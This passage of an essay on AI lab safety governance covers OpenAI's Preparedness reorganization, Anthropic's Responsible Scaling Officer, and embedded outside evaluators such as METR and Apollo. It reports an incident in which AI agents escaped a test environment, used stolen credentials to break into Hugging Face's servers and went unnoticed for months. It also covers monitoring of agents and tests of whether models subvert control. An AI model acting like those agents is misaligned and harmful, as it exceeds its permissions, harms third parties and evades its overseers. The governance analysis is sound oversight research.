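This gives the committee a form of authority over launches, which Article 41 of the DSA does not give a platform's head of compliance. Two state officials can also hold OpenAI to the arrangement, so Altman can't undo it just by reorganizing the company. But the committee's members are outside directors, and the testers who could warn them work several levels below the executives whose decisions they review.

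The rules that the committee oversees have also become more flexible. The first framework barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, so it would not necessarily have kept a model as capable as Astra off the market. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, OpenAI could consider relaxing its approach to a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided over the change, and some praised OpenAI for publishing an updated framework at all. Still, a company that can loosen its thresholds can weaken a safety team without changing its reporting line.

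In 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain to regulators how it meets California's law and the EU code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy for the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond the law. The distinction could matter in a dispute because California requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, and a promise made only in another document may be harder to enforce.

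### The Hugging Face incident and the Astra slowdown

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model that had no part in the attack.

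The dates matter because critics connected both events to the reported break-up of Preparedness. The date of the break-up comes from the Financial Times. The other dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and from the company's later post on Astra's release.

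| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| End of July | OpenAI breaks up Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses internal work on the model that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
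| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms the Critical finding and judges Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |

The break-up can't have caused the Hugging Face incident, which came first. The Next Web reports that the agents' escape went on for months before anyone noticed. If so, it also began before the July merger under Glaese, when OpenAI still had a separate Preparedness team, but that doesn't show the team was useless. OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on what it considered riskiest, internal use of its models and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every test in which a model used tools. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell whether a different reporting line would have corrected this misjudgment of the risk.

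The August slowdown is better evidence that safety findings could still stop work. OpenAI's posts refer only to "we", so it is unclear from them whether the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the board committee made the decision. The evaluations that prompted the slowdown ran in the days before August 7, after the reported break-up, which counts against the idea that OpenAI had lost the ability to make a threshold finding. But the testers applied definitions the company had written much earlier, and they may have been the same people doing the same work under a new manager.

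Part of the slowdown also started before the finding. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with access to the internet. Technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference, earlier in the week of August 7, that the company was already slowing its testing to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework therefore does not explain the whole delay, and some of the delay came before the reorganization.

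The circumstances also favored caution. As with Twitter's delay of Fleets before the 2020 election, the slowdown came when everyone in the company knew about the danger. Members of Congress were demanding answers about rogue agents. A finding about a less well-known risk, at a time with no scandal, would be a harder test of whether the safety staff can delay a model.

The safeguards improved. OpenAI built a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been running. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to access off-limits systems in 56% of runs when OpenAI left its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running alignment projects, which aim to make models behave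 as their developers intend. Those projects probably began before July, so the merger can't explain much of the improvement.

OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at launch and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate cyber defense work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that the new research controls had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". An executive responsible for both research and safety has to accept these drawbacks in one part of the job to get the benefits in the other.

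### Whether safety belongs inside research

Chen gave speed as one reason for the July merger. He told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so the demands on safety were growing. He wanted safety work "integrated with frontier-model development", with an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team that receives a finished model a few days before launch can find problems, but by then they are hard to fix.

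The August measures support this argument. OpenAI had to isolate training runs from the internet, rebuild shared services and monitor the models' reasoning and actions, all inside research systems that an outside safety team might not have been able to change. The monitors also come with an unusual rule that had no equivalent at Twitter's Site Integrity team. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff on duty don't need to persuade an executive first, because the default is to stop.

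That rule covers an emergency during training, when a pause of a few hours is relatively minor. The critics are more persuasive about decisions to hold back a finished product for months. They argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to block a launch, as TNW summarizes the objection. This is a problem even if Glaese is careful, because when a risk is uncertain and the training run is late, the same person has to judge the warning and answer for the delay.

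To avoid this conflict, the EU code of practice keeps the executive who monitors severe risks out of research and product development. Glaese's title combines research and safety, but OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else or justified a different arrangement. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by naming the person who holds that role.

Leike told the Financial Times in August that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of "shiny products", the phrase he had used when he resigned. He had run Superalignment, so he knew how the company treated requests for resources in 2024, but he had since joined Anthropic and could no longer see OpenAI's decisions from inside. The company's commercial motives are easier to document. Engadget reported that OpenAI called the changes to Preparedness streamlining, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.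 Neither remark establishes that he considered safety a side quest.

Testing was also under pressure before the merger. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and a spokesperson responded by pointing Obsolete to the updated framework. If testing gets even shorter in 2027, the reorganization will be only one possible reason. It would be more useful to compare how many days testers had with each major model before and after July 2026, what they recommended, and whether the company changed the launch as a result. OpenAI could publish most of that information without revealing anything about how its models work.

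### Since September 2026

Paul Christiano, a well-known critic of the industry, joined the nonprofit's board and the board committee on September 9. He had helped develop the main method of training models on human feedback while working at OpenAI, and left in 2021 to found an alignment research center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge them by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

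In its article on Christiano's appointment, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported that the committee has the final say over new models, including Astra, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The appointment gives the committee more technical knowledge and perhaps a member more willing to object, but it does not give the testers a reporting line to him.

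A few weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It wrote in an internal memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). When asked which policies the three had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly.

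Korbak, Wang and Balesni took their case to the board committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council in an October 8 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by mistake, through access OpenAI had given her for recruiting, and reported it within minutes.

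If the letter is accurate, telling your managers what you are doing offers little protection when the company later decides that your work broke the rules. If OpenAI is right, the researchers ignored clear policies and the case has little to do with their reporting line. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. The board committee could ask to see the investigation, and has good reason to, because even if the firings were justified, employees who don't know what the rules allow may stop passing on findings that the committee needs. The letter asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

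OpenAI told staff that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included letting outside auditors work inside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside auditing organizations. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 cover a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and an updated specification for model behavior, but not the promised revision of the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version therefore appears to still be in force, although the company wrote in August that it needed a broader approach.

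## Safety decision-makers at other labs, and outside evaluators

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, so Anthropic gives a safety official more formal power. Both companies have also begun letting outside evaluators work in their offices, with access to evidence that few outsiders used to see.

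### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO's powers come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

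The RSO also interprets the policy in unclear cases, reviews major contracts, and monitors whether the safety work has enough resources. These powers go beyond what Article 41 of the DSA gives a platform's head of compliance, but the RSO may be easier to remove. The governance section of Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whom the RSO reports to or who can remove them, and the approval procedure has no rule for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, requiring the RSO's approval may do little to constrain the chief executive in a serious dispute.

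The RSO can have another job, since the policy requires only "a designated member of staff". In October 2024 Anthropic chose Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A research executive knows enough to question a risk assessment, but has much the same conflict of interest as Mia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect part of the board, normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. But both bodies must approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. For example, the board and the Trust would have to approve if Anthropic concluded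 that AI systems like its own had made a biological attack much more likely, but that releasing another one would barely change the odds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes this as a special case. Whether the two bodies must approve can depend on who judges how large a role the argument played.

Employees have other ways to raise concerns. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report. Employees can report possible violations of the policy anonymously, either to the RSO or to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO also goes to a board member. At Twitter, Anika Collier Navaroli's warnings about incitement seem to have gone no further than the head of trust and safety. A second recipient could have helped her. But Anthropic's channel is for policy violations, and an employee who disagrees with the Risk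 Report because they think a model is more dangerous may not have a violation to report.

A threshold finding also has less automatic effect than it used to. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now makes promises about its own plans and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That could be true, but the RSO can now find that a model has crossed a threshold without the policy requiring Anthropic to meet the stricter standard.

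For automated research, Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is harder to meet than its plans for itself. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic plans measures such as logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require controls on the chief executive too. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay its work until catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it thinks it still has that lead.

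### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan approved by a corporate governance body, which could be DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A chief executive can't get rid of a committee as easily as a single official, but with three possible committees, a tester may not know which one has to act. DeepMind revised the framework in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the new version includes external evaluations only "as appropriate", which lets the company decide when an outsider should check its work.

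At Microsoft and Meta, senior managers decide whether to release a model. Under the frameworks the two companies published in February 2025, Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates rule on a recommendation to deploy, and a leadership team at Meta can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's framework, published that August, makes named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. Any of these companies may have changed who decides since then.

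Google, Microsoft and Meta have also reorganized their responsible AI staff in ways that resemble the platforms' reorganizations. In March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products, The Information reported. In January 2024, Google moved staff from its Responsible Innovation team, which checked new products against the company's AI principles, into trust and safety.

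These teams mostly worked on the ethics of products rather than on severe risks from advanced models, so what happened to them is weak evidence about who would decide today whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Meta's change most resembles the break-up of Facebook's Civic Integrity team. The staff moved closer to the engineers, but also closer to managers who had products to launch.

Less is known about xAI. In February 2026, during a wave of departures, a former employee told The Verge that safety was effectively dead as an organization there, but this is one person's account. Musk's record at X is better documented. He overruled its safety team on the Walsh documentary, which suggests that at xAI his own view would matter more than any risk owner's title.

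In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. Microsoft was not graded. The overall grades combine all six subjects, so they can't show whether a company has a good reporting line. OpenAI's grade also came before its 2026 reorganizations.

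The panel also relied on what companies chose to report about themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed outside organizations that had tested its o3 model before release, including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes. These testers received early versions of the model and the final candidates. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether the lab's own monitoring works or what its staff think of the risks.

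### METR inside Anthropic

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems. At about the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write out as they work, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

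After the Hugging Face incident, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signaled general support, which is a much weaker commitment.

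Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

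METR has already disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. Such a disagreement would normally stay inside a company, but the public learned of this one within about three months of the report.

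Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public Risk Report leaves out important information. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly decides that a model hasn't, nothing requires an outsider to check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request an outside review at any time, whatever Anthropic decides about the threshold. It gained that power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log.

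Redactions are a bigger limitation. Also on November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

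This is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but the same information is valuable to Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more. They also can't check METR's reasoning, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much of the argument is missing.

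### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own ideas about outside assessment on September 22. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they consisted of four areas to examine and seven principles, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense if the finding is a hole in a monitoring system that a model or an attacker could exploit, but less sense if the finding is that a risk assessment reached the wrong conclusion.

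On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each assessor has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
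| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, with their reasoning, and selected tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on unreleased models |
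| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The internal workings of models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

Apollo Research's project at OpenAI is the largest of those whose staffing is public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside the company for four months. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting control, that strong tests can't provoke them into it, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavorable, and if the company refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

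Transluce published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce is taking no payment. OpenAI approves the evaluators in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what it didn't get. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

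The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is probably the most important restriction. Labs use their newest models internally for months, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers came from an internal test. If Transluce found a serious problem in an unreleased model, the public might not hear about it until after release, if at all.

### The critics and the labs' replies

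Critics of OpenAI's program mostly compare it with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find blind spots. Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone it hasn't approved, and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

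OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI defends the program as a start, but its replies don't show that assessors have employee-like access, and Transluce's description of its own access contradicts that idea.

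Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, but argued that the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than an independent assessment. Goodfire may help OpenAI make its models safer, but a team that mainly helps a lab's researchers is not in a good position to judge them.

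Access also creates security risks for the labs. An evaluator with an employee's access can see valuable secrets unrelated to the assessment, and attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. These measures would protect most secrets without restricting which employees an evaluator can talk to.

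A more basic objection to METR's work at Anthropic came a month before the October announcement, when *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges noted that accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

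Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewers nor their managers may have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. The rule covers Gyges's example, but not friendships or a shared office. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can afford to hire, but six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

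Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so would be embarrassing, and METR could make it public, which is a real deterrent while people are paying attention. Illinois' SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, makes some outside scrutiny compulsory. It requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, but only to check their compliance with the law.

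Other researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to do the evaluators' job. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A company's model may do well on an alignment test, for example, only because training taught it to pass. Apollo's plan to test four specific claims is one response, because readers can at least see what would count against each claim. But if Cotra is right, even an evaluator with unlimited access might be unable to tell whether a model is safe. More people would then need to see the evidence, which the redactions at Anthropic make difficult.

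No embedded evaluator at either lab is known to have authority over launches. Before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each lab make a senior safety employee accountable for its response to the findings, and that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government.

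Transluce's agreement already includes part of this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take its concerns to the committee without going through the executives.

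## Which platform lessons carry over to AI labs

Unlike a Transluce researcher, an OpenAI employee with a worrying finding normally has to take it to a manager first, as safety staff did at Twitter and Facebook. AI labs can learn from what happened to those platforms' warnings only if platform safety and AI safety work are similar enough, and a few people have now done both.

### People who have worked in both fields

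Dave Willner helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In his 2024 talk *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, he argued that platforms moderate badly mainly because sorting content consistently is very hard, whatever the company's values. Facebook once asked 12 employees with a year's experience to classify child sexual abuse material independently, and they agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner said the main methods of training AI models to behave well have the same weakness, because people or other AI systems must first sort examples of good and bad behavior.

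If he is right, a new reporting line won't fix the hardest part of safety work. A team with inconsistent judgement will block some of the wrong launches if it gains the power to block them. Labs face this problem too, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic showed. But the reporting line affects whether a team gets the staff and computing power to make its tests more reliable.

Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, written by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, compares generative AI safety work to going through fifteen years of content moderation all at once. It also describes how the work differs from platform moderation. Platform investigators often catch abuse by its pattern, such as how quickly accounts reshare a false story, but most chatbot conversations involve one user and one model, so there is less of a pattern to find. There is also no post to take down,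 because the model composes each answer as it goes. The piece therefore favors putting most of the effort into training the model to answer well and using filters as a last resort. Forum AI's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, if training is the best fix, safety staff need to work closely with the researchers who do it.

Sahar Massachi, who worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team and co-founded a group for platform safety staff, sees even less difference between the fields. After a podcast interview with Willner and an OpenAI safety researcher, Massachi wrote in the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* that aligning AI is also integrity work because it involves trade-offs and incentives. Most management jobs would fit that definition too.

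OpenAI has a separate team that detects misuse of its products, which the job advertisement *TLM Integrity* places in Applied Engineering. This is the OpenAI work that most resembles a platform's, and the platform lessons apply almost unchanged when, for example, someone uses the products to run a scam. The lessons need more adapting for the staff who test unreleased models.

### Interviews with responsible AI staff

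Responsible AI teams fall somewhere between the two fields. They check AI products for problems such as unfair treatment of some groups, and some of them work at social media companies. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organizations. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, including some on trust and safety or civic integrity teams. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at eight companies, half of whom worked at social media firms.

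Responsible AI work became more formal between 2019 and 2023. When Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019, 11 were volunteering their time and 14 were working alone. Companies mostly acted under pressure from the press or regulators. By 2023, some of the companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study required a responsible AI review before each release.

Even so, the staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures recalled being told, about a major launch three months away, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The product team made the final decision in disputes. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed accepted this, because they saw their job as providing information and didn't think they knew enough about the product to decide. That view is reasonable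 when the trade-off is between fairness and cost, but less reasonable when the risk falls mainly on people outside the company.

The staff had more influence during a crisis, when managers let them make changes quickly, and when there was a legal reason to act. One person said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Problems that posed no legal risk had almost no chance of being fixed if the fix would badly hurt the product.

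Without formal authority, staff relied on personal relationships, and reorganizations broke them. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three different bosses in three months, and that he couldn't find out what earlier staff had already tried. Each reorganization therefore does some harm even if the new structure is better, so the turnover at the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team is a reason for concern. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

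Later research found a similar mix of progress and weakness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found more specialist jobs and routine testing since 2023. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Most of the evidence is what staff said about their own jobs, and only two of the studies included controlled experiments. Product managers might describe the same disputes differently. The three interview studies also aren't about teams that test for catastrophic risks, so they are better evidence about how technology companies treat internal critics than about frontier safety.

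### What is different at a lab

A platform makes millions of small enforcement decisions, while a lab makes a few large ones about which models to train and release. A platform can estimate its error rate by rechecking a sample of its decisions, but a lab makes too few for this to be very informative. A release procedure that fails one time in five would still get through six releases without a failure about 26% of the time, so a clean record over a year or two is weak evidence that the procedure works.

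Lab testers also have to argue from forecasts of harm, because they have no victims to point to. Ahlawat and colleagues report that product leaders tended to treat such risks as hypothetical.

Written thresholds give AI labs an advantage over responsible AI teams. Ali and colleagues found that when responsible AI staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. A tester with a written threshold only has to persuade people that the model has reached it, not that the danger matters, although the lab can still rewrite the policy that sets it.

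Outsiders can test a platform's enforcement without its permission, but not a model that only a lab's employees use. In Rakova and colleagues' interviews, press coverage was among the main reasons companies acted. It will rarely help with a problem in an unreleased model unless an embedded evaluator reports the problem or someone leaks it.

Finally, lab safety work requires access to the models and a lot of computing power. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, an article for people considering such jobs, suggests that the resources inside these companies might let them do much better work. A platform investigator can do a great deal with a database and some search tools, but a model tester may need days on a cluster and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. This is a practical argument for keeping testers close to research.

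### The five powers at a lab

Twitter's disinformation experts had to beg other departments for engineers. The lesson applies even more strongly to AI labs, where safety testers need computing power and researchers' time. Facebook could give Civic Integrity its own engineers, but a lab is unlikely to build a second research cluster for its testers, so they will have to compete with other projects for the existing one. Reporting to the research chief gives them easier access to the cluster but lets that executive decide how much of it they get. A public promise of computing power may not help much, if Jan Leike's account of OpenAI's Superalignment team is right. A board committee could approve the testers' share each year and publish how much they used.

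**Launch authority.** Twitter's experts could warn managers about Birdwatch but couldn't delay it. This lesson carries over because lab testers who can only advise can't delay a launch either. A veto is more practical at a lab than at a platform, because a lab has time for a long meeting about each major model, while a slow review of every change would hold up a company like Meta. That may change if labs keep releasing models more often, as OpenAI's research chief said the company was doing.

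A veto over public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so the authority has to cover training and internal use as well. It also has to continue after launch. Massachi has pointed out that on a platform tuned for growth, almost any safety measure reduces growth somewhat, so other teams can improve their own results by undoing it, often unknowingly. In the same way, teams at an AI lab could easily weaken filters that block some legitimate cyber defense work.

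In a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted many people, from individual employees to board members, to be able to stop an AI system, with no way to overrule them. That goes too far if safety judgements are as inconsistent as Willner suggests. If only the board could overrule a hold, and only in writing, a manager with a deadline couldn't overrule the testers, but the board could still correct the testers' mistakes.

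**Exceptions.** Facebook let its lobbyists and chief executive influence exceptions for politicians and celebrities. The closest equivalent at a lab is the decision about how to treat a test result near a threshold. The lesson still applies, although a lab that reads its own policy generously is making an exception for itself rather than for people whose goodwill it wants. A lab will also have too few borderline cases for anyone to look for a pattern of favoritism, as the Facebook data scientist did with conservative publishers, so the written reasons for each decision matter more. Labs are also starting to face exceptions more like Facebook's, since someone at OpenAI has to decide which customers get Astra's restricted cyber abilities.

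**Access to findings.** At Twitter, warnings about incitement seem to have gone no further than the head of trust and safety. A test result at an AI lab can also go no further than one manager, and fewer outsiders could discover the same problem. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that staff had already known about problems that made the news after their companies released generative AI systems.

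Written policies do little to widen access to information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 75% for describing how the company governs safety, but 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments. The framework mentions both as sources of advice but doesn't specify what OpenAI would tell them. California's channel for anonymous reports helps only if an employee decides to use it, so automatically sending every threshold result to the board committee would be more reliable.

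**Removing the head of safety.** X's head of safety could not enforce a written rule against its owner's wishes, and resigned soon afterwards for reasons that are unclear. A lab's chief executive can usually replace the head of safety too, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who can remove its Responsible Scaling Officer. This lesson mostly carries over, but lab researchers may have more bargaining power. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) complained that no leader in the field had spoken out against that year's cutbacks. Some workers told Platformer they feared for their jobs or safety. AI researchers such as Leike have spoken out more, perhaps because rival labs want to hire them.

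A threat to resign can make a chief executive reconsider, but if the person follows through, the company loses someone who understands the problem. One trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that he had left an earlier company because he expected to have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Protection from removal would have given him a reason to stay.

### A cyber finding ten days before launch

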